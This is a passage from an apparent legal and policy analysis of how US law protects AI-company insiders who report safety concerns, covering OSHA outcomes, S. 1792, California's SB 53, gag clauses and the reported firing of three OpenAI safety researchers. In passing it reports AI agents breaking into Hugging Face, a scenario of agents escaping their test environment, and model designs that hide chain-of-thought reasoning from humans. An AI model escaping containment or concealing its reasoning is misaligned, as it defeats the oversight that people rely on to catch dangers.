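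Official figures on outcomes cover only the investigation. The table totals the results OSHA published for fiscal years 2018 through 2023.

| Law | Complaints decided | Upheld or settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety, section 11(c) | 12,957 | 27% | 54% | No such right | 19% |
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 803 | 21% | 58% | 11% | 10% |
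| Aviation | 484 | 19% | 68% | No such right | 12% |
| Nuclear | 159 | 28% | 57% | 4% | 11% |

Almost all successful complaints end in settlements, and the figures don't include the amounts. Across all the statutes it enforces, OSHA upheld 203 of about 19,000 complaints, roughly one percent. Many more people never get an investigation. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. An insider who files with the agency will probably get either a settlement or a dismissal, and would be wise to prepare for a dismissal.

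The figures also don't include how many workers who objected to a dismissal went on to win. Workers under section 11(c), who have no right to a hearing after a dismissal, did better than aviation workers, who have that right. The cases differ too much to tell whether the right to a hearing makes employers more likely to settle, since section 11(c) complaints come from every kind of workplace and many may be small enough to settle cheaply.

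### When only the government can sue

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employees who report dangers to workers. An employee has 30 days to file a retaliation complaint. If OSHA upholds it, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue the employer. If they refuse, the employee cannot sue under the act, as the electrician Roger Wood learned after waiting more than five years. The Sixth Circuit established this rule in 1980, and other courts have agreed.

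A worker whose retaliation complaint OSHA dismisses can ask its whistleblower directorate for a review. According to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, the directorate may uphold the dismissal, send the case back for more investigation or refer it to the Labor Department's lawyers. The worker gets no hearing, cannot question the employer and cannot take the result to an independent judge.

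In fiscal 2025, OSHA cut the average age of pending requests for these reviews from 332 days to 85, and the number pending fell by 61 percent. The agency did not report how many reviews overturned a dismissal. The average age of its pending investigations also fell, from 187 days to 151, even though its whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey.

Section 11(c) would not help the evaluator, but it could matter to a technician who reports faulty wiring in an AI company's data centre. If her retaliation complaint were dismissed, she would have weaker rights than a colleague who reported accounting fraud, even though her report might have saved lives. Congress passed section 11(c) in 1970, and most of the whistleblower statutes it has passed since give workers more control over their cases.

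### Miners, contractors and federal employees

A miner has 60 days after the alleged retaliation to complain to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, another part of the Labor Department. If his complaint isn't frivolous, the government asks for him to be temporarily reinstated while it pursues the case. If the department concludes that no retaliation occurred, he has 30 days to bring his own case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. The commission is independent of the department, so the officials who rejected his complaint don't decide the case.

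Employees of most federal contractors have the strongest position. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, they have three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract, who investigates. The head of the agency then grants or denies relief. If the agency head denies relief or issues no order within 210 days, the employee has two years to sue the contractor in federal district court, which decides the case afresh (de novo). She doesn't have to object to the denial or keep an administrative case open in the meantime.

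This law could apply to an AI developer that sells its models to the federal government. It protects employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only if they report to a listed recipient, such as an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An evaluator who told such a manager about the missing tests before she told anyone else might be able to use it.

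When a federal employee takes a retaliation case from the Office of Special Counsel to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative judge hears it first. The employee can then petition the board's members to overturn the judge's decision. The members granted 17 percent of petitions in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026). The board wins more than 90 percent of the cases that employees appeal to the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from most board decisions.

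The board is also often unable to decide cases. It had too few members to vote from 2017 to 2022, and again for most of 2025 after President Trump fired a member. In about 40 percent of appeals since it resumed work, one of its two current members has withdrawn because of a possible conflict of interest. The board then can't decide the appeal, and the judge's decision becomes final by default. The acting chair, Henry Kerner, used to run the Office of Special Counsel, and nearly all his withdrawals are in whistleblower cases. A spokesman told Bloomberg Law that many of the withdrawals came from a backlog and do not reflect the normal rate.

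Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) employees have a separate system, and its record is a warning to anyone drafting a kick-out right. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 50 retaliation complaints that the Justice Department's adjudicating and appeals offices closed from 2018 to 2022. Just under half did not meet the basic legal requirements for a complaint, eight ended in settlement, and four led to an order to remedy the retaliation. The longest case took about six and a half years.

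In 2022 Congress let FBI employees take retaliation complaints to the Merit Systems Protection Board if they had no final determination within 180 days. But the law counted the 180 days from when "the Federal Bureau of Investigation" received the allegation, and other offices in the Justice Department receive these complaints. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) found that no part of the department could work out when the 180 days began, and that officials could not agree on which office's decision counted as final.

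| Who complains | Time to complain | After a dismissal | Access to a federal trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation workers | 90 days | Objection within 30 days, then a fresh hearing | No |
| Workers reporting workplace hazards, section 11(c) | 30 days | Internal review at OSHA | Only if the government sues |
| Employees reporting fraud at listed companies | 180 days | Objection within 30 days, then a fresh hearing | After 180 days without a final decision |
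| Nuclear workers | 180 days | Objection within 30 days, then a fresh hearing | After one year without a final decision |
| Miners | 60 days | Own case before an independent commission, within 30 days | No |
| Employees of federal contractors | Three years | Lawsuit against the employer, within two years | On a denial, or after 210 days without an order |
| Federal employees | No strict limit | Merit Systems Protection Board | No, but a court of appeals can review the board |
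| AI insiders, if S. 1792 passed | 90 days | Objection within 30 days, then a fresh hearing | After 180 days without a final decision |

### A fired insider under S. 1792

Section 3(b) of S. 1792, the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would let an insider complain to the Secretary of Labor under the aviation rules and procedures in 42121(b), including their burdens of proof. If she had no final decision within 180 days, and the delay was not due to her own bad faith, she would have a kick-out right to sue the employer in federal district court and could ask for a jury.

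Suppose the bill has become law and the evaluator's company fires her on 1 March. OSHA handles her complaint and dismisses it, and she receives the letter the same day.

| Date | Days since she filed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | | The company fires her |
| 1 April | 0 | She complains to the Secretary of Labor |
| 30 May | 59 | Last day on which she could have complained |
| 31 May | 60 | OSHA's findings are due |
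| 10 June | 70 | OSHA dismisses the complaint, ten days late |
| 10 July | 100 | Last day to object |
| 28 September | 180 | If there is still no final decision, she can go to court |

If she objects on 9 July, her case goes to an administrative law judge, who is very unlikely to decide it in the 81 days before 28 September. After that date she can leave the case with the judge or sue the company. If the judge did rule against her quickly, for example because her complaint had a legal defect, she would have to petition the board within ten business days to stop the ruling from becoming final.

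If she does nothing, the dismissal becomes the Secretary's final decision on 10 July, 80 days before she could have gone to court. She loses the hearing and the appeals to the board and the court of appeals. She also loses the jury trial, because the bill allows a lawsuit only if the Secretary has not issued a final decision in time. She therefore cannot do nothing until 28 September and then sue, although the 180-day rule might seem to allow it.

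An insider is therefore better off under the bill when the investigators are slow. If OSHA were still working on her complaint on 28 September, she could sue without having objected, whereas after a quick dismissal she would need to know that she had 30 days to object.

A whistleblower who misses the deadline to request a hearing might have one argument left, that the dismissal never became final. Under the aviation statute, a "preliminary order" becomes final when nobody asks for a hearing, but OSHA issues such an order only when it upholds a complaint. A dismissal comes only with findings. The aviation regulation makes those findings final too, but S. 1792 refers to the statute, not the regulation. The argument is weak because the Labor Department would almost certainly write the same rule for AI cases, as it did for Affordable Care Act complaints in OSHA's *Objections to the findings and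 the preliminary order*.

If she won, the bill would entitle her to reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An evaluator who earned $20,000 a month and spent 20 months out of work would be owed $800,000, before interest and any adjustment for other earnings. The aviation law awards lost pay only once. The bill would also prevent an employer from using a contract to waive these rights or to force her into arbitration first. But it borrows only subsection (b) of the aviation law, so it leaves out subsection (c), which lets workers ask a court to enforce the department's duties.

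It is also uncertain who would investigate. OSHA has proposed keeping only section 11(c) and moving its 24 other whistleblower statutes, with 38 of its 114 staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. AI complaints would presumably go there. Conn Maciel Carey notes that the department has not explained how that office's procedures might differ.

### Ninety days or six years

S. 1792 sets a much longer time limit for lawsuits than for complaints, which could mislead an insider. Under the U.S. Senate text, she may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the important facts, and never after ten years. If she has just been fired, she might reasonably conclude that she has years to decide.

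A whistleblower has 90 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under the aviation procedure that governs these complaints. She can sue only if she has first filed that complaint, so the longer limits on lawsuits help only someone who complained on time, objected to any dismissal, and then took a while to go to court. In a similar case in 2015, the Fourth Circuit applied a general four-year limit to the Sarbanes-Oxley lawsuit of a finance chief who had first complained to OSHA.

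An insider who missed the 90-day deadline could try filing late, objecting when OSHA dismissed the complaint as late, and suing on the 181st day, arguing that the bill gives lawsuits their own time limit. The company would argue that a late complaint doesn't count. It would probably win, because the bill applies the aviation law's "rules and procedures" to the complaint, and it is hard to argue that a filing deadline isn't one of them. The department does sometimes excuse lateness, such as when a worker complained in time but to the wrong agency.

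An insider may not even have six years to sue. If her lawsuit has to meet both the six-year and the three-year limits, she would normally have only three years, because she learns that she has been fired on the day it happens. But the ten-year limit would then have no purpose, because the six-year limit would always expire first. A court might therefore let her sue if she met either limit, and treat ten years as the maximum for retaliation that her employer had concealed.

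The mismatch probably comes from the laws the bill was modeled on. The same six-, three- and ten-year limits, along with double back pay, appear in the 2010 law that protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those whistleblowers can sue their employers directly, so the long limit is the only one they have to meet. S. 1792 combines that limit with a procedure that begins with a 90-day deadline, so an insider who spent her first three months out of work negotiating severance could lose the right to sue before the talks ended.

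## Is an insider protected from reprisal while contesting a dismissal?

The evaluator still works for her company when the California Attorney General closes her complaint, so anything she does to contest the closure could get her fired. The closure does not end her protection, but under US law its strength depends mainly on whom she tells. Reports to officials are much better protected than lawsuits or disclosures to outside experts or journalists.

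| What she does next | SB 53 | S. 1792, if it passed | Federal law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to the Attorney General again | Protected | Protected if she reports a danger or a breach of federal law | Probably protected if her company is a federal contractor |
| Goes to a second agency | Protected if the agency is federal | Protected on the same condition | Depends on the agency and subject |
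| Writes to Congress | Unclear | Protected on the same condition | Protected if her company is a federal contractor |
| Sues the regulator | Unclear | Unclear | Probably protected if her company is a federal contractor |
| Consults an outside safety organisation | Not protected | Not protected, with one possible exception | Not protected |
| Speaks to the press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only in group disputes over working conditions |

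### Going back to officials

SB 53 protects a covered employee who discloses information to the Attorney General, and this protection is not limited to her first report. A court would probably reject a company's argument that a second letter discloses nothing because the office already knows the facts. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub had fired a bartender after she complained to its owner about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. That case interpreted the state's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 uses the same verb.

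An insider's protection would be weaker if her second letter only criticised the office for closing the file. SB 53 protects disclosures of information about the company, so each letter should repeat what the company did.

A second letter may also help her prove that the company punished her for reporting. Under another California law, SB 497, a court presumes retaliation if the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, as Gitau and colleagues explain. The office took eight weeks to close the evaluator's file, so only 34 days of that period remain when its letter arrives. A new report would arguably start another 90 days, which would cover most of the four months before the release. The company could still rebut the presumption with evidence that it acted for a different reason.

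An insider who goes to a second agency may be protected only if she does so before her company retaliates. The 2010 law that protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers employees of unlisted companies too, but only if they have reported to the commission itself. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against a manager who had told only his superiors before his company fired him. An insider who thinks her company deceived investors should therefore write to the commission before raising the matter with her manager again.

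SB 53 doesn't cover reports to New York, but an insider who makes one could rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", without limiting them to California agencies, and it covers reports that a state statute was breached. It also bars employers from punishing someone because they believe she may report later.

The same law protects people who give information to a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. Answering a congressional committee's questions is therefore safer for an insider than writing unprompted to a single member. Answering a demand from one legislator falls in between. Representative Greg Casar promised to send OpenAI such a demand in October 2026 after it fired three safety researchers, according to Common Dreams.

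### Suing the regulator

Section 3(a)(2) of S. 1792 would protect an insider for "initiating, testifying in, or assisting in" an investigation or a "judicial or administrative action of" a regulatory or law enforcement agency. The action must relate to the information she reported. It is unclear whether the provision covers a lawsuit she brings against the agency.

The company's argument rests on the word "of". An action of an agency is naturally one that the agency brings, not one brought against it. The phrase comes almost word for word from the 2010 securities law, which protects people who help with actions "of the Commission", meaning the SEC's own cases. Congress used wider wording in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects an employee who files or assists in a proceeding "relating to" an alleged violation, and the aviation law has a similar clause. S. 1792 borrows the aviation law's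 procedure but leaves that clause out.

The insider's argument rests on the word "initiating". A private person cannot file a case on an agency's behalf, so a bill that protects her for initiating a judicial action arguably means one she files herself. She could add that the bill is meant to bring information about AI dangers to officials, and that suing to make an agency act on her information serves that purpose. The company would reply that a whistleblower initiates an agency's action by giving the agency the evidence that prompts it to act. The company's reading is probably better, because it gives every word a meaning and *Digital Realty* shows that the Supreme Court will not stretch a whistleblower law beyond its text.

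The insider has a better argument under section 3(a)(1), which protects people who provide information to an agency or the Attorney General. Anyone who sues a federal agency must send the complaint to that agency and the Attorney General. If the complaint describes the missing tests, she has given that information to two recipients on the bill's list. Similarly, if the evaluator petitioned a California court over the closure, she would have to serve the petition on the state Attorney General, whom SB 53 names. The company might then claim that it fired her because of the publicity, and she would have to show that her disclosure to officials also played a part in the firing.

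Congress could settle the question by adding courts to the list of recipients, as it did for employees of federal contractors in 41 U.S.C. 4712, which lists "a court or grand jury". If the evaluator's company sells its model to the federal government, that statute may be her strongest protection when she sues.

### Does the closure make her belief unreasonable?

SB 53 and S. 1792 protect only insiders who reasonably believe what they report, so a company may cite the dismissal as proof that its employee was wrong. That argument should fail for a report made before the dismissal, because judges and labour officials look at what the employee knew when she made it.

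In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board applied this approach to two employees of a company that runs clinical trials. They had accused colleagues of recording false times for tests on patients. The board asked whether a person with the same training and experience, in the same circumstances, could have believed there was a violation. The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), where it protected two company lawyers who had suspected fraud without being sure. The court reasoned that requiring proof before an employee can ask for an investigation would defeat the purpose of the law.

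When the evaluator makes later reports, the dismissal is one of the facts she knows, and its weight depends on the reason for it. The dismissal letter gives no reason, so she cannot tell from it whether anyone ran the tests. A letter citing lack of staff would be no more damaging to her position. But if the office had explained that another team ran the tests and had sent her the results, she could not reasonably repeat her allegation unless she had grounds to doubt those results.

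Her expertise could then count against her. In *Wallace v. Andeavor* (2019), an oil company executive believed that his employer had misstated its revenue by including certain taxes, but the company's public filings disclosed the practice. The Fifth Circuit held that someone with his training could not reasonably believe investors had been misled. A court would likewise expect an experienced evaluator to read the test results before calling them false.

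The office might instead have decided that the framework allowed the company to skip the tests. She could still reasonably disagree, since a regulator's letter doesn't bind a court. Her disagreement would be harder to defend as reasonable if a judge had already adopted the company's reading.

A closure could hurt the insider more under S. 1792 if she has to rely on the bill's clause about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting that phrase because a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. A regulator's decision to take no action would strengthen that defence, though the insider would need only a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate.

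### Trade secrets and court filings

A company can punish an insider for how she reported as well as what she reported. If she copied files, it may accuse her of stealing trade secrets (commercially valuable information that a company keeps secret).

The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), also covers what an insider tells a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation of law. It applies to contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees in a federal trade-secret suit against an employee who wasn't notified.

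The immunity also covers a document filed in a lawsuit, if the insider files it under seal. The evaluator could therefore include a trade secret in a petition against the regulator. But the judge decides whether the document stays sealed, and courts generally want a strong reason because the public has a right to see their records. She would be safer leaving the secret out. She can usually report that nobody ran a required test, which probably isn't a trade secret, without describing the model's internal design, which probably is.

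The statute bars liability only under trade-secret law, so a company could still sue an insider for breach of contract. It also doesn't authorise her to open files she has no right to access. Even an insider who qualifies for the immunity may have to prove it after the company has sued. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager had removed documents from his office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's case at the outset because the record did not yet show what he had taken or how he meant to use it.

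An insider who goes to court also loses the anonymity that a regulator can offer. Federal rules require a complaint to name the parties, and judges allow pseudonyms only in unusual cases. The Ninth Circuit allowed pseudonyms in 2000 for garment workers in Saipan who feared deportation and arrest. An evaluator who feared only for her career would have a weaker case for using one. A retaliation complaint under S. 1792 would not be anonymous, because the bill would require officials to notify every person named in it, including the employer.

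### Gag clauses

Non-disclosure agreements cover more than trade secrets. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to give up their right to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. The restriction had no end date and covered even public facts (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali and colleagues). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

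SB 53 bans gag clauses, so an agreement cannot lawfully stop the evaluator from writing to the Attorney General again. The agreement may still bind her when she talks to someone the statute does not list.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the commission's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The commission need not show that the agreement silenced anybody. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the defence contractor KBR $130,000 over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss those investigations without the legal department's approval, though it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from contacting it. In 2023 it fined a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, over its severance agreements, so the rule applies to privately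 held AI developers too. But it covers only communications with the SEC about securities law.

Gitau and colleagues argue that an insider who is unsure of her rights may stay silent because of a non-disclosure clause that no court would enforce. They want to ban such clauses outright, on the model of Rule 21F-17. Bullock and Arnold think that the ban on contractual waivers in S. 1792 would solve the problem, but Gitau and colleagues have the more realistic view of how these agreements work, since Kokotajlo had to decide whether to sign before anyone could tell him what a judge would do.

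### Outside experts and journalists

The evaluator might want to ask an independent specialist whether the missing tests mattered. SB 53 protects her when she tells certain colleagues, but a safety organisation is not on its list. S. 1792 would protect reports to officials, supervisors and others "working for the employer" who can investigate the problem. She could argue that this includes a specialist the company brought in to examine its models, particularly if the company gave the specialist authority to investigate. The company would say that the specialist works for an independent organisation.

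She can get advice more safely by showing documents to a lawyer, within the limits of the trade-secret immunity, or by asking a specialist a question that reveals nothing confidential. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, runs a service called Third Opinion that puts such questions to independent experts anonymously.

Both lists also exclude journalists. Bullock and Arnold treat this as a limit meant to stop disgruntled employees from passing technical secrets to competitors. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was similarly strict in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak financial controls. The auditors argued that a news story might bring the problem to the attention of Congress or law enforcement, but the court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected reports to those bodies, not leaks to the media.

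US labour law offers a narrow exception. It protects employees who are not supervisors when they act together over their own working conditions, including when they take the dispute to the press. It rarely protects employees who raise a danger to other people. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for the residents and not for themselves.

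An insider who goes public can lose her protection but still help a regulator. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes a warning from current and former employees about an irreversible loss of control. EU law would protect some such public disclosures after an official report had failed.

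### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute centres on contacts with outside safety organisations, for which an insider has the least protection.

The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three researchers had worked on keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, visible to humans. Balesni had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He told the newspaper that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and that he had removed company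 secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on the company's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

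OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

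The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company objected that he spoke too much to safety organisations. Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal especially unclear.

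In an open letter, the three warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak and asked OpenAI not to use the firings as a "pretext" for withdrawing from its work with outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), notes that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators. Koch runs AIWI and campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, so he is not neutral, but the dates are right.

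The timing doesn't prove retaliation. A company has a legitimate interest in finding out who leaked the design of its most valuable product, and even a developer that welcomes auditors may keep such details from them. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic recently agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, excluding model architectures. But a company can also use a leak investigation as a pretext to remove people whose objections it dislikes.

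The law would probably treat the researchers' outside contacts and their internal warnings differently. The Wall Street Journal describes no report by any of them to a regulator, and neither Redwood nor METR is a recipient that SB 53 protects. Their best claim would be that OpenAI fired them partly for warning their superiors. They would have to show that those warnings concerned a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act, which is harder for a proposal about future designs than for a report of a skipped test. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them even without the warnings, not just that it also disliked the Signal messages.

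OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled or the rule it says each of them broke. In its statement, the company said it did not believe "a back and forth would be productive". Nobody has publicly established who spoke to The Information, and Greenblatt denies that he did. Investigators also questioned other employees. If any of them had used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, that would be important evidence of the company's motive, but it is not known whether any did. It is also not known who decided to fire the three researchers, or what those people knew about the researchers' safety warnings. A retaliation lawsuit could force OpenAI to answer these questions under oath.

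## What rights could lawmakers give AI developers' insiders?

No US statute lets an AI insider contest a regulator's decision to close a safety complaint, and the main reform proposals would not change that. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), propose twelve amendments to S. 1792 that would protect more people and more kinds of report, punish companies that retaliate, and allow some disclosures to the public. None of them specifies what an agency must do with a report, probably because S. 1792 is an employment bill and gives no agency the job of investigating AI safety.

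*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a companion guide by two of the same authors, recommends that any office receiving AI reports have technical expertise, acknowledge each report and give feedback by fixed deadlines, and publish anonymised figures on outcomes and processing times. Independent fact-finders would oversee investigations, with input from the whistleblower. If the office still closed the file, the insider would know more than the evaluator does, but the guide offers her no next step.

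There is little evidence for Ganz and Koch's claim that the expectation that nothing will happen is the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that doubt about whether anyone would act had weighed on at least 12 of 30 well-known whistleblowers, compared with 13 for fear of retaliation and 14 for social pressure. All 30 reported anyway, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many people such doubts have kept from reporting.

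The same cases suggest why slow remedies work less well for AI. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years, so a court ruling after two years could still have stopped some of it. The evaluator's company will release its model about 120 days after the closing letter, long before such a ruling.

### What is different about AI

A reviewer needs a rule to judge the company's conduct against, and AI law has few such rules. SB 53 mostly holds a developer to its own framework, so a right that depends on a breach of the framework rewards companies for promising little. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, raised a similar objection when the state's expert group seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only if the company had broken its own policies. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive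 by requiring a developer that skips a test, relying on a phrase such as "where appropriate", to write down its reason at the time. Even a reviewer who can't judge the test could then check whether the record exists and when the company made it.

Some dangers break no rule. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, warned officials that the agents might escape their test environment. If the office correctly replied that no law forbade the risk, a right to contest the reply would not help her. She would need a law requiring the office to pass her warning to someone who could act on it.

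The evidence for a safety complaint is often secret, and some of it is dangerous to publish. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of its employees, and might help hostile states reproduce dangerous abilities. An evaluator can allege, without revealing such secrets, that nobody ran a test. But proving it may require test questions about weapons, so any review has to happen in an office that can store them safely.

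Few people can judge whether a missing evaluation mattered, and many of them work for the developers or own shares in them. Bullock and Arnold add that an agency may have no clear chain of command for handling insiders' reports, so good information can go unused. They recommend a secure government office or hotline with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on reports.

The person who reports a catastrophic risk is rarely the person it would harm, so a statute has to grant her the right to contest a closure because she made the report, without requiring an injury. It also has to define who qualifies. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, quotes a critic who objects that SB 53 leaves out external auditors and contractors. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include many outside evaluators.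 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that wider protection costs developers more, because they may need extra reporting channels. This objection is weaker against a right to contest a closure, because the regulator would do most of the work.

### Written reasons by a deadline

The cheapest right is a proper explanation. A clause for California might read:

> The Attorney General shall acknowledge a report within 7 days. Within 60 days, the office shall tell the person who made the report whether it will act and why, which allegations it examined, and whether it asked the developer for records.

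The FRONTIER Act would require the government to give developers prompt written reasons when it refuses to lift an emergency order. Lawmakers could give insiders the same right when a regulator dismisses their safety complaints.

The cost depends on how many reports arrive. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that it has only 30 to 50 staff to sort tips, which means each handles about 500 or more a year, too many to answer each with a careful letter. An office for frontier AI would receive far fewer reports, since only a handful of companies meet SB 53's thresholds for large developers. A developer would pay almost nothing unless the office asked it for records.

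An office can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a stock phrase, as federal election commissioners did when they cited their discretion in a single sentence. The clause would therefore require the office to say what it did as well as what it concluded. Complainants could also abuse the right by sending the same allegation every month. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets authorities deal briefly with repeat reports that add no new information, and a US statute could copy that rule.

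The evaluator would have received the office's reasons with the closing letter, so she would have had all 120 days to use them. If the office had accepted the company's word that another team ran the test, she could have named people who would know whether that was true. But the clause gives her no way to make the office read her reply.

### A second opinion

A right to review by someone new would solve that problem.

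> Within 15 days of a closure, the person who made the report may ask for a review. An official who took no part in the closure must decide within 30 days. If the decision depends on a technical question, the official may refer it to three independent specialists, who have 30 more days.

When victims in England and Wales asked for reviews of prosecutors' decisions, about one in seven of those decisions was overturned. Petitioners to the US nuclear regulator rarely got the orders they wanted, but they were asking for action against a plant, which is much more than a new review of a file. The rate in England and Wales is therefore the better guide to the evaluator's chances. Her chances might be higher if the first lawyer had not understood the evaluation, and lower if the office had preferred other cases.

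Specialists would help most when the dispute is about facts. The evaluator's case may depend on whether anyone ran a particular test, and a specialist with access to the company's logs could probably settle that in a day or two. The panel's workload could be small. If ten insiders a year asked for a review and three specialists spent five days on each case, the panel would need 150 working days, less than one full-time job.

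Finding specialists without a stake in the result would be harder. States could share a panel, and New York has already recruited a university research centre to help review developers' frameworks. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog for frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises US stockbrokers. Such a watchdog would have the right expertise, but an insider might reasonably doubt its independence.

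Companies would worry that specialists might carry secrets to competitors, and that employees who had lost an internal argument about research priorities would use the panel to reopen it. The statute could bar anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the panel, impose confidentiality duties, and limit the panel to the question the official asked. The developer should also have a chance to respond before any finding that could affect a release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that federal export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models that month, and that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Policy experts objected to such ad hoc action.

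If everyone met the clause's deadlines, the evaluator would have an answer by day 45, or by day 75 with a panel. But agencies often run late. If her review took as long as OSHA's reviews of dismissed retaliation complaints, she would have an answer around day 100 at OSHA's 2025 pace, or more than seven months after the release at its earlier pace.

### A lawsuit over a late decision

Deadlines need a consequence, or agencies will miss them, as the vehicle safety regulator did with the Tesla petition.

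> If the office has not decided within 60 days, the person who made the report may ask the superior court to order a decision within 14 days. The office may extend the 60 days once, by 30 days, if it explains the delay in writing.

This right doesn't help the evaluator, because the office closed her file after eight weeks. It would have helped if the office had stayed silent. She sent her first letter about 176 days before the release, so she could have gone to court on day 61 and plausibly had an order before day 120. The order would require the office to make a decision but not a particular one, and an office under pressure might find it easiest to close the file.

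The main risk is that complaints from people with lawyers would be handled first. An official facing a court deadline has to put that complaint ahead of others, including more serious ones from people who cannot afford to sue. The single extension reduces this problem, and lawmakers could let a judge grant a longer one if the office showed that it was working on a graver danger.

Drafters should put this right in state law if they can, because in federal court a missed deadline does not by itself give standing. Under *FEC v. Akins*, a statute that entitled the insider to written reasons might help her establish standing a little, but in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court suggested that people denied information must also show some harm that followed.

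### Court review of the closure

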